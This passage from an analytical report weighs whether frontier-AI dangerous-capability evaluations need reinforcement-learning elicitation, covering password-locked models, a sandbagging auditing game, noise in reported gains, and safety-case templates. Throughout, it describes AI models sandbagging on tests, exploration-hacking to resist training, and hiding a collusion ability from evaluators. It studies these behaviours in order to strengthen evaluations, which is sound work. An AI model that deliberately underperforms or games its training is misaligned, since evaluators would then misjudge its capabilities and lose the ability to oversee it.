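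The gpt-oss study OpenAI published that August is close to what Adler had asked for, but it covers only an open-weight model. By then, OpenAI had rewritten the commitment to depend on the access attackers will have.

A commenter on Adler's post had been making the same point since 2022, when his team was helping to start dangerous-capability testing. He recalled warning that the effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning became an important part of it, and being told that it would in time. Another participant pointed out that companies sometimes already have versions of a model specialised for some field and don't seem to test those either, though doing so would require no new training run.

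Nine assessments published between December 2024 and July 2026, including two by METR, touch on elicitation. None has the lack of reinforcement learning specifically as its main complaint. Adler mainly objects to the lack of task-specific training, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* presents such training as an advantage evaluators could have. Stein-Perlman and METR's sabotage review criticise scaffolds, tools or the number of attempts. Five of the nine object to missing explanations or details: both of METR's reviews, Stein-Perlman, Reed and colleagues, and the paper on testing before and after mitigations. Greenblatt mainly doubts that the scores rule out High, and the Future of Life Institute grades disclosure without singling out training.

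These reviews don't show that the critics considered reinforcement learning unnecessary, because several wrote before August 2025, when OpenAI first published a detailed example of the method. They also had simpler and more urgent failures to point to, such as a company giving its model one attempt and no tools. A poor scaffold is also much easier for outsiders to prove than a lack of training. METR could run a public benchmark on a closed model with its own tools and publish a higher score, but outsiders usually can't train the model to check whether training would have raised its score.

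## How much can reinforcement learning add to a measured capability?

In published experiments, further training has raised test scores by anywhere from nothing measurable to tens of percentage points. The gain depends heavily on what the training has to do. A single example can be enough to bring out an ability that a model already has. It is much harder to show that training has added an ability the model lacked, and researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning adds one.

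### Bringing out a hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say a model has a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable by this standard, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. The definition excludes abilities that only training can bring out, although an attacker with the model's parameters could use those too.

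Evaluators don't normally know what a model is hiding, so they can't tell how much of it a method has recovered. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by building models with a hidden ability of known size. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Then they tried to recover the ability without the password. One way to express the share recovered is

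R = (S_trained − S_locked) / (S_password − S_locked),

where S_locked is the score without the password, S_password is the score with it, and S_trained is the score without it after training. An R of 1 means that training has recovered everything the password would have unlocked.

The main experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, supervised fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations.

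For reinforcement learning, Greenblatt and colleagues assumed that nobody could write good demonstrations but that a grader could recognise a correct answer. One method, expert iteration, had the locked model produce 640 answers per round and trained it on the best 64. Over 50 rounds, this came to 32,000 graded answers. Another method trained the model on pairs of its own answers to the same problem, where one had scored higher than the other.

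Both methods recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining bugs. They did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a model so weak at the subject that it rarely produced a correct solution. When the locked model imitated a source of random text instead, reinforcement learning produced no improvement. So a model can have a large hidden ability and show no gain from training because its visible answers are too poor to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations beforehand often helped reinforcement learning reach a high score sooner.

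These results may overstate how much reinforcement learning can add. The weak model had learned to imitate the strong one, so its attempts gave the training something to reinforce. A real model hiding an ability might not produce such attempts. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that a model might resist reinforcement learning, so a score that stays flat during training doesn't prove that the ability is absent.

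#### The UK sandbagging game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested elicitation under conditions closer to those of a real assessment. The researchers, mostly from UK AISI, split into a red team and a blue team. The red team prepared five models, two of them trained to underperform on at least one test, and the blue team had to identify those two.

Using prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' internal states, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. Once it could train the models, it got two right. It still did badly because training also raised the scores of some honest models, which made them look as if they had been sandbagging. But training on a single correct demonstration from a stronger model brought each sandbagging model up to full performance on the task demonstrated.

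One of the sandbagging models, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. The password raised its score by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by 35, so R was about 2.7. The extra 22 points must have come from something other than the ability that the password unlocked. The demonstration may have taught Oak better habits with tools. Part of the gain may also be an artefact, because the team kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test itself. The blue team did not see this result during the game, because its 80 person-hours ran out before it could set up training on tasks that require tools.

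The game also exposed a weakness in tests that rely on a helpful-only model, because a model that no longer refuses can still be hiding an ability. Training against refusals brought refusal rates close to zero, but it did not raise the sandbagging models' scores, most of which fell. Earlier studies had succeeded with this method, though often with training data much closer to the tests.

Training on a different task was also an unreliable substitute. It worked on the model that underperformed broadly, but not on Oak. Training Oak on an example from a general reasoning test raised its score on that test by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score. A developer that wants to rule out sandbagging on hacking tests would therefore have to train the model on hacking tasks.

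Taylor and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning throughout. They suggest reinforcement learning, which they did not test, for tasks where nobody can write a good example answer but somebody can reliably judge the results.

### Adding an ability the model lacked

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes the sceptical case by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the original models solved a larger share of the problems at least once. The original models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning draws on abilities the original model already has, whereas training on a stronger model's answers can add new ones.

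Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256, as an invented example shows. Suppose an untrained model solves half the tasks in a test in 5% of attempts and the other half in 1%. Its pass@1 is 3%. Its pass@256 is about 96%, because even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 80% on the easier half and lowers it to zero on the harder half, pass@1 rises to 40% and pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who gets one attempt, but it can solve fewer of the tasks, however many attempts it gets.

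*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) reviews evidence for and against the view that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. In favour, it cites the ProRL project, which trained for much longer than usual and reported solutions that sampling from the original model could not reach, with the largest gains where the original model had struggled. Another project gave extra reward for correct answers to which the model had assigned a low probability, and the model then proved more theorems when it had several attempts at each. The paper also reports meaningful gains in areas that pre-training covers thinly, such as logic and tabular data, when the training tasks came from the same area.

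The dispute continued in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) took the optimistic side in its title. A curriculum is a planned sequence of training tasks, usually from easy to hard. Prakash and Buvanesh's puzzle experiment showed on a small scale that training on easier tasks can make hard ones learnable.

Part of the disagreement is about how to interpret success over many attempts. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time, so an untrained model can match a trained one by luck. Some researchers therefore count a success only if the reasoning is also valid, and Tu and colleagues report that gains from reinforcement learning often look larger by that measure. The problem rarely arises in hacking challenges, because flags are too hard to guess.

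The answer affects how much an evaluator can learn without training the model. If the sceptics are right about a domain, pass@k for a large k is a rough ceiling on the model's single-attempt score after reinforcement learning. The evaluator can measure it by running the model many times without that extra training. If the optimists are right, this ceiling may be too low, most likely after long training in a field the model has hardly practised.

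Reinforcement learning can help attackers whether it raises pass@k or only pass@1. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, distinguish between targets that an attacker can reset and targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts. Someone analysing a program on their own machine can start again as often as they like, so pass@k describes what they can get from a model. Someone attacking a live login page may be locked out after a few failures, so they need a high chance of success on the first attempt (pass@1). Even the sceptics agree that reinforcement learning can provide this.

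A small gain in reliability on short tasks can produce a much larger gain on a long attack. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and each works 80% of the time independently of the others, the whole attack works 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it works 60% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can retry some of them, so these figures are only a guide.

### Why the measured gains are unreliable

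In 2025, researchers began retesting models whose developers had reported large gains from reinforcement learning, mostly in mathematics. Tu and colleagues tested several of them with the same set-up and averaged the scores from 32 attempts at each question. The table gives percentage scores on AIME-24, a 30-question mathematics test.

| Model | Score its developers reported | Score when retested |
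|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| DAPO-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 |

Some of these differences arise because developers used different metrics or settings, so they aren't evidence that anyone's training failed. But they show how much a score can change for reasons unrelated to the model. A score after training that is 16 points too high overstates the gain from training by 16 points.

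#### Unequal budgets and weak baselines

Unequal test budgets are a common cause of inflated gains. Some reports compared a trained model given many attempts per question with an original model given only one or a few, then attributed the whole difference to training. Tu and colleagues want developers to give both models the same number of attempts and to plot each model's score against that number.

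Even with equal budgets, a comparison can be unfair if the original model runs under poor conditions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing the hardware alone moved scores by up to 8 points. The researchers recommend testing each model at its own best settings.

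If the untrained model in a dangerous-capability test has a bad prompt and keeps answering in the wrong format, reinforcement learning will teach it the format, and the gain will look like new skill in, for example, virology. To measure what the training added, the evaluator has to compare the trained model with the untrained model given the best possible prompting and scaffolding.

#### Noise

On a 30-question test, each question is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices), and found that scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points between runs. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests.

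Repeating a test doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. At a success rate of about 30%, two independent scores on 100 questions can differ by up to 13 points by chance, at the usual 95% level. Distinguishing a 5-point gain from chance would take about 650 questions. Giving both versions of a model the same questions reduces that number, but many dangerous-capability tests have about 100 questions or fewer, and a gain of that size would still be hard to detect with them.

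#### Fewer unanswered questions

Reinforcement learning also makes models more willing to answer. On a test of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while R1, which DeepSeek trained heavily with reinforcement learning, left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both attempted, scoring 34.6% compared with 27.5% for DeepSeek-V3.

In a smaller pair of models, an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a reinforcement-trained model from the same family left 103. But accuracy on the questions both attempted fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. If a test counts blanks as wrong, a model like this could gain points just by guessing more often. Tu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of unanswered questions alongside the score.

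#### Contamination

To check whether models had seen the test questions before, Tu and colleagues gave them the first 80% of each problem and scored whether they could reproduce the rest and reach the correct answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B succeeded on 58% of an older set of mathematics problems but on none from a 2025 competition. A small Llama model scored 2.8% and 0%, respectively. The most likely explanation is that Qwen's training data contained much of the older set. If reinforcement learning raises Qwen's score on that set, the gain could reflect better recall rather than better reasoning.

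Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning scored significantly lower on newer tests than on older ones, as one would expect if their developers had tuned them to the older tests. Gains from supervised fine-tuning carried over more consistently.

Most of these faults exaggerate what reinforcement learning adds. Tu and colleagues still consider the method effective where a computer can check the answers, but they treat the claimed gains in reasoning as provisional until developers control for the faults.

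### Gains in hacking and biology

Wei and colleagues asked how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with very little money. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters, and allowed eight hours of computing on a single H100 chip or the equivalent, which cost less than $36. The unmodified agent solved an average of 58% of 36 high-school-level challenges with one attempt at each. The best method raised that to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%, or about eight more challenges.

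The best method was prompting, so the 40% gain doesn't measure what training adds. After each failure, the model read a record of what it had done and wrote itself new advice for the next attempt. An attacker who can reset the target could do the same, so the gain is realistic for that attacker. But it includes the benefit of extra attempts, because the baseline had one attempt and the improved agent could have up to 15.

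The team also fine-tuned the agent on its 33 successful attempts at 54 practice hacking challenges from the same collection. This resembles the first round of expert iteration more than a full reinforcement-learning run. After five passes through the data, the agent did better than the original on the test challenges, whether it had one attempt or several. After ten passes, it did better on the practice challenges with a single attempt but worse on both the practice and test challenges with many attempts, which is the trade-off the sceptics describe.

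Collecting the attempts, fine-tuning the model and testing it used 7.1 hours of the eight-hour budget, leaving time for only about three further attempts at each challenge. With so little computing power, prompting was bound to look better than training.

An attacker with more money would face a different choice. Even the low end of the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed is almost 28,000 times Wei and colleagues' budget. Wei and colleagues note that a more sophisticated attacker might add reinforcement learning, so their result is a floor for this agent. It is a poor guide to frontier models because o3 was already solving most of OpenAI's high-school challenges, which leaves little room for improvement at that level.

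When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hazardous tasks, its scores on four biology tests rose by 0.3 to 4.6 points. Some models in the UK sandbagging game gained more from a single demonstration. One honest model gained 10 points on difficult science questions, though the team had again picked the best-scoring stage of training. The reinforcement learning that gpt-oss had already received may explain much of the difference.

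### Does earlier reinforcement learning leave less to gain?

The closest comparison comes from Hochlehnert and colleagues, who retested small models under the same set-up. They found that reinforcement learning had helped base models (those with little training beyond the initial phase) but had given DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models little or no statistically significant gain.

DeepSeek made those distilled models by supervised fine-tuning on the output of R1, which had been trained with heavy reinforcement learning. The distilled models had no reinforcement learning of their own, so they are only a stand-in for a model that has been through it. Even after reinforcement learning, the base models often did worse than versions that their developers had simply tuned to follow instructions. Any competent fine-tuning would therefore probably have produced some of the base models' gain.

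Still, one would expect diminishing returns. Early training corrects common faults, such as stopping too soon or formatting an answer badly, so later runs have fewer to fix. Wallace and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the small gain in hacking.

Earlier training uses up the easy gains only in the fields it covered. R1's heavy training in mathematics and code, for example, barely helped it on METR's long tasks with tools. A model with similar training may therefore still have much to gain in virology or in long cyber operations.

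The gain also depends on how well the run is done. Open-RS3, STILL-3 and DeepScaleR all started from the same distilled DeepSeek model, but DeepScaleR scored 7.6 points higher than Open-RS3 on the common retest. The test has only 30 questions, so that difference is uncertain. But if one team's methods can add that much more than another's, a small gain from a single run is weak evidence that no other run would do better.

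### What range can an evaluator defend?

A defensible estimate is that one competent run of reinforcement learning would add 0 to 5 points on tests made up of short tasks, if the model has already had long reinforcement learning on similar work, no longer refuses, and has good tools. The biology results for gpt-oss fall in that range, and the retests of distilled models are consistent with it. An attacker might achieve a larger gain, and many tests are too small to distinguish a gain of 5 points from none.

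The allowance should be much larger if the model fails because of bad habits, such as malformed tool calls, or may be underperforming on purpose. Taylor and colleagues' results on science questions and hacking challenges suggest an allowance of 10 to 35 points. Gains were larger at tic-tac-toe, but a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. All these gains came from supervised fine-tuning, so applying them to reinforcement learning assumes the model already succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts. That assumption is reasonable for tasks with a reliable grader, given Greenblatt and colleagues' results on code.

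None of these experiments supports an upper limit on the gain from long training in a field that the model has hardly practised. An evaluator can learn more from the model's own repeated attempts than from gains reported for other models. Suppose a score of 60% represents the capability threshold, and the model scores 25% with one attempt before training. If it reaches only 35% with 256 attempts, better reliability would not be enough to reach the threshold, and an attacker would have to teach it to solve tasks it has never solved. If it reaches 70%, the model already produces the successes that reinforcement learning needs, and an allowance of 5 points for gains from training would be hard to justify.

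## Does leaving it out weaken a claim of inability?

Leaving out RL elicitation weakens an inability claim when someone the claim covers could train the model and that training could plausibly raise the score to the threshold. The omission matters much less when nobody the claim covers can train the model, or when the score is too low for any realistic gain to reach the threshold. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to estimate how much training would raise the score, even if nobody has run it.

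### The margin test

As before, T is the score that stands in for the capability threshold. S is now the measured score, and E is the measurement error, meaning how far chance could have pulled that score below its true value. G is the gain that the relevant actor could get by training the model. The claim survives if

S + E + G < T.

In an invented example, the threshold is 50, the score is 38 and the error is 4, so the highest plausible score before any training is 42. The claim of inability still holds if training adds 3 points, for a total of 45, but not if it adds 15, for a total of 57. The break-even gain is 8 points, which anyone can calculate from the threshold, score and error without running any training. The remaining question is whether the actor could gain 8 points, and published experiments have found gains both above and below that.

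G should be a high estimate, not an average. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that training would add 3 points and a 20% chance that it would add 15. The average gain of 5.4 passes the test, but the claim still has a 20% chance of being false. Adding a pessimistic G to a pessimistic E is somewhat overcautious, since both are unlikely to be right at once. Testing on four times as many tasks would roughly halve E to 2 and raise the break-even gain to 10, but it would not reduce the gain from training.

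The closest published version of this test is an example protocol from METR (2024) for assessing whether a model could do serious harm autonomously. Evaluators repeat the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval lies below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it. They then adjust the score for possible later improvements, by an amount that depends on whether the developer wants to keep the weights on a server, deploy the model or build a larger version. If the developer wants to publish the weights, the adjustment has to allow for fine-tuning by other people. METR gave rough estimates of how much elicitation can add, but did not yet have a mapping from scores to safeguards that it felt able to defend.

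METR's protocol also shows that a modest gain in success rate can mean a large gain in capability. It sorts tasks into levels, each with tasks four times as long as those in the level below, and adds up the average success rate at each level to get L. The model's horizon is 4^L minutes. If training raised the success rate by 10 percentage points on each of five levels, L would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double.

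### Where the safety-case templates put the assumption

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one published template, a step of the argument depends on G being small.

Near the bottom of their cyber template, Goemans and colleagues place a supporting claim, C7.x, that the testers did not under-elicit the model. The conclusion that the model can't do the task depends on this claim as well as on the test result. They split the claim into two parts, that the testers made enough effort and that the model was not sandbagging. They assume, without evidence, that there is no other way to under-elicit a model.

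A team that omitted RL elicitation would have to defend the omission as part of its claim about effort. Goemans and colleagues make the required effort depend on the attacker, so limited elicitation may be enough for unsophisticated ones. Their most demanding standard adds tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning on specific data, and testers continue until their improvements bring diminishing returns. Their template lists supervised fine-tuning as evidence but does not mention reinforcement learning. It also includes an objection to the fine-tuning evidence, that a state might own a private database of software vulnerabilities and use it to write better demonstrations than the evaluators can. They suggest setting a conservative threshold in response. In the margin test, this means the developer lowers T because it doesn't know G.

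Clymer and colleagues set a stricter standard. They count a model as unable to cause harm only if it would be too weak to do so even with its weights published and every restriction removed. G is then always the gain available to someone who holds the weights, whether or not the developer plans to release them. Clymer and colleagues also distinguish the premise that fine-tuning brings out what the model can do now from the premise that the model will remain incapable while people modify it, or while it learns, during deployment. An RL elicitation run is evidence on both. A developer that skips it can still support the second premise by forecasting or by monitoring the model, but monitoring only works while the weights are secure.

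So the templates differ on a closed model that customers can only prompt. If the risk model covers only those customers, the omission may be harmless under Goemans and colleagues' approach, but it leaves a gap under Clymer and colleagues'. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by stating whom its claim covers. Neither template is an established standard, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* warns that its own sketch of an inability case might not be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems.

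### Whose training counts

**A closed model without fine-tuning.** Customers who can only send prompts gain nothing from training, but the evaluator still has to allow for better prompts and tools. In its protocol's elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) points out that this gain is hard to limit even if nobody can steal or fine-tune the model, because many users will try many approaches. RL elicitation could serve as a generous stand-in for all those users. If a model still fails a task after training on similar ones, it is less likely that somebody will find a prompt that works. Leaving out the RL run therefore gives somewhat less assurance that the model is incapable, but it doesn't omit anything these customers could do themselves.

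When a developer keeps a model closed but lets customers fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, the test should match what a customer could do with the service, including getting past its screening. A run on the developer's full training system would probably overstate how much capability a customer could gain, while a test of a helpful-only model could miss the gain altogether. Leaving out this test is hard to justify because the developer already runs the service needed for it.

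If a model's weights are open, the relevant actor is the most capable team that would train the model and share the result, because a novice can download what that team has trained. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from Redwood Research, concedes that a developer probably can't produce a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community.

This gets harder over time. In the invented example, suppose an attacker could gain 3 points at release and 2 more each year as methods improve. The gain would pass the break-even point of 8 after two and a half years. A new test could reveal the problem, but nobody could recall the copies. Goemans and colleagues therefore want more foresight in a safety case for an open model.

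A group that can steal a model's weights from a leading developer probably has money and skilled staff, so the test has to match a serious training effort, perhaps by a state with private data. Good security makes theft less likely but does not reduce G. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* adds that preventing theft becomes critical if a safety case depends on evaluators having access that attackers lack.

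**Further training by the developer.** The developer has more resources than any outsider and usually intends to improve the model. In this case, G is the improvement between one test and the next. Google DeepMind has argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and objected that the developer would be working to add some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. One of these is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which the developer would work on because it also makes a product more useful.

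Barrett and colleagues want such a case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They also describe a rule in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular test are also below the dangerous level. That rule is safe only if the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level is larger than any capability gain between tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one framework 25% for explaining how it accounts for later post-training gains. The framework mentions a "safety buffer", but the reviewers wanted to know which enhancements or forecasts it was based on.

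### What people could do, and what the model might do

These routes all concern people who change or use a model. In what Redwood Research calls human-bounding elicitation, the evaluator tries to find an upper limit on the dangerous performance such a person could get out of the model. In generalization-bounding elicitation, the evaluator tries to find an upper limit on what the model might do without such a person, if something it encounters in deployment brings out behaviour that the tests missed.

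In human-bounding elicitation, a red team stands in for the attackers, and the assessment depends on whether the team has more labour and skill than they do. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team probably has more people than the terrorists could recruit, and it can learn the same training methods as they are published. The team needs to use reinforcement learning if the attackers could, whether the training reveals an existing ability or teaches a new one, because the attackers benefit either way.

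That difference matters a great deal for generalization-bounding elicitation. If nobody will train the deployed model on a task, an ability it acquired only in the test run is weak evidence of how it will behave. Redwood Research suspects that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could learn to behave harmfully whenever its prompt contained the date 2024. Evaluators can try to reveal abilities without teaching them by making the training tasks less like the test tasks. But then the model might sandbag only on the test tasks, where training would never correct it.

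A random split doesn't fully solve this when there are few tasks. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, and a model that sandbags only on colluding with other models. If collusion is one of the test tasks, the model can do its best throughout training and still hide its ability to collude.

Reinforcement learning has two advantages over supervised fine-tuning here. First, the model trains on its own attempts. In supervised fine-tuning, a model may be able to tell that a human demonstration is not its own writing, so it could imitate the demonstration faithfully in training and still underperform when it writes for itself. Second, reinforcement learning can find strategies that people would not think to demonstrate. On RE-Bench, for instance, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did.

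A particular weakness of reinforcement learning is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying promising strategies so that training never rewards them. Redwood Research suggests that people could propose strategies and check that the model tries them properly, perhaps with other models trained to help. It says the design of such procedures is underexplored.

Redwood Research thought that models at the time were not capable of targeted sandbagging, in which case prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. That is harder to assume now, because OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that it probably could not reliably detect sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra.

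Barrett and colleagues' review shows that even good tests can leave much uncertain. They judged that Google DeepMind's results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was poor at the particular stealth and awareness tasks tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked those abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had also not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. RL elicitation could have helped with the sandbagging problem, but it would still have measured behaviour on chosen tasks rather than in real use.

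Reinforcement-learning elicitation could not have corrected a mistake about which abilities matter, because a better estimate of G doesn't make the conclusion safe if T is in the wrong place. Google DeepMind assumed that severe harm would require stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, but Barrett and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without anyone hiding anything.

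### The case for requiring it

After release, the users of a popular model together put far more effort into it than any evaluator could beforehand. Training the model before release is one of the few ways to make up for the difference.

A low score can also reflect faults that have little to do with ability. In its guidelines, METR calls a failure spurious if a bug fix, a better tool or a small amount of training would remove it across nearly all tasks. Examples are refusing, giving up early and submitting an answer without checking it. As an easier alternative to training, METR allows evaluators to count these runs as successes.

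Suppose the score of 38 in the invented example came from 100 tasks, and someone reading the transcripts finds that 9 of the 62 failures were malformed tool calls. Counting those as successes raises the score to 47, and with an error of 4 it could be as high as 51, so the claim fails without any training run. The substitute doesn't help with what METR calls real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, because no one knows in advance whether training would fix them. For those, METR wants evaluators to attempt improvements on a separate set of practice tasks.

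Outside evaluators have a further reason to train the model. METR notes that they may worry a developer has adjusted the model to fail the specific tests while keeping most of the underlying ability. Such an adjustment is harder to hide from an evaluator who tries to raise the score.

RL elicitation needs tasks that a grader can score, suitable data, and people who know how to run the training. The case for requiring it is therefore weaker where the relevant attacker would lack any of these.

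### The replies, and the routes they answer

Some of the reasons developers can give for leaving the run out are evidence that G is small. Others concern the resources needed to find out, and these can justify not training the model but don't strengthen the claim of inability.

| Route | Resources the test must match | Reply that helps most | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, prompting only | Customers with good prompts and scaffolds | Monitored access, with repeat tests | Prompts nobody has tried |
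| Closed model, customer training | A customer using the service's tasks and graders | Monitored access; earlier training, for familiar skills | Training data that looks harmless |
| Open weights | The best team that would share a trained copy, now or later | A wide margin | Better methods after release |
| Stolen weights | A team able to steal the model, perhaps a state's | A wide margin | Private data and expertise |
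| Developer's own training | The developer | A wide margin, until the next test | Gains between tests |

#### "The model is already heavily trained"

If the developer has already trained a model extensively on similar tasks, an attacker may find few easy gains left. METR (2024) tested a version of this idea with GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks. OpenAI's own post-training had raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and used a model trained on human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes added another 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once it has been competently trained for this kind of work, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

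That experiment predates reasoning models, and METR could use only supervised fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. METR also warned that dangerous skills might be further from what OpenAI had optimised, leaving more to gain. The small gains from training gpt-oss are better evidence for the reply.

The reply is strongest for customers and early users of open weights who would be training skills the developer has already trained. It is weaker for a thief with private data, or in a field where the model has had little training. It does not apply to the developer's own next round of training, which is meant to add capability.

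Even a sound version of the reply can't support a claim whose margin is too small. In the invented example, the reply might justify a training gain of 3. If the score were 45 instead of 38, the total would be 52, and the claim would still fail.

#### "The margin is wide"

This reply can work on every route because it doesn't need a precise value for G. In the invented example, a score of 10 would leave room for a gain of 36 points, so a developer could skip the run with much less risk. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can manage only a very simple version of a cyberattack, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and a real attack.

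The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* presents its template as a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. Confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, partly because the threshold may be wrong. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* similarly accepts weak elicitation, provided the developer is carrying out the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. It is hard to know when to switch to the full evaluation, since a weak test may miss the point at which it is needed. One solution would be to start RL elicitation once the break-even gain falls to a level that training has reached elsewhere.

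The reply is getting weaker for frontier models. METR's 2024 protocol included a very conservative bound based on a horizon of one hour. If a model's horizon was shorter than that, METR thought it unlikely that deploying it, or even scaling it up fourfold, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. METR now calculates horizons differently, but the leading models succeed at tasks many times that long. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI (2025)* predicts that inability arguments will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems. For open-weight models, the margin must also cover improvements in method for as long as people use copies of the weights.

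#### "Access is monitored"

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can screen training data, watch how customers use the model and withdraw it. It can also repeat its tests as training methods improve. Redwood Research recommends treating a changing deployment as a series of short, fixed periods and assessing each one. This approach works well for both kinds of closed model but fails for open and stolen weights.

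But screening and withdrawal are safeguards. Goemans and colleagues would call an argument based on them a control argument, meaning that the model can't do the harm given the protections around it. Such an argument may justify offering a fine-tuning service, but it doesn't show that a customer who got past the screening would fail.

#### "Training a dangerous model is itself hazardous"

Besides the risk that the trained model or the method leaks, Barrett and colleagues raise the concern that reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools may produce unwanted behaviour such as acquiring resources. A forum discussion, *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, describes a dilemma in which evaluators either miss relevant capabilities and create false confidence, or do public work that helps everyone make models more capable.

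A developer can avoid part of the dilemma by having an outsider confirm the result without publishing the method. The hazard of creating the trained model remains. That is a serious reason for restraint when the model is closed, because the trained version would not otherwise exist, but a poor one when the weights are open, since attackers can make their own version. If a developer considers the trained model too dangerous to keep on its own secure servers, that is a strong reason not to publish weights that others could use to make it.

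If the weights might be stolen, a reinforcement-learning run would show what a thief could achieve with them, but it would also create a more dangerous model to steal. Training on harmless tasks that need similar skills would reduce that danger but make the estimate less reliable.

#### "Elicitation has no natural end"

A critic can object to any test because there is always another method to try. METR's guidelines include a stopping rule. Evaluators first deal with every spurious failure on the practice tasks. They can stop once they have addressed all the major types of failure, or once they have addressed the five biggest causes and found that new ones keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score. METR calls these recommendations informed guesses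 that it has not fully tested.

The Frontier Model Forum's limit on elicitation is what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve. This limit also works for customers and criminal groups, because an evaluator can match their budgets. A state's resources are finite too, but an evaluator may not be able to match them. For the developer's own training, the limit is what it could do before the next test.

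With open weights, no single budget sets the limit, and the objection is largely correct. But it doesn't favour the developer. If an evaluator cannot put an upper bound on G, the claim of inability remains uncertain whether or not anyone runs the training, and a developer whose model scores near the threshold has no basis for saying that it will stay below.
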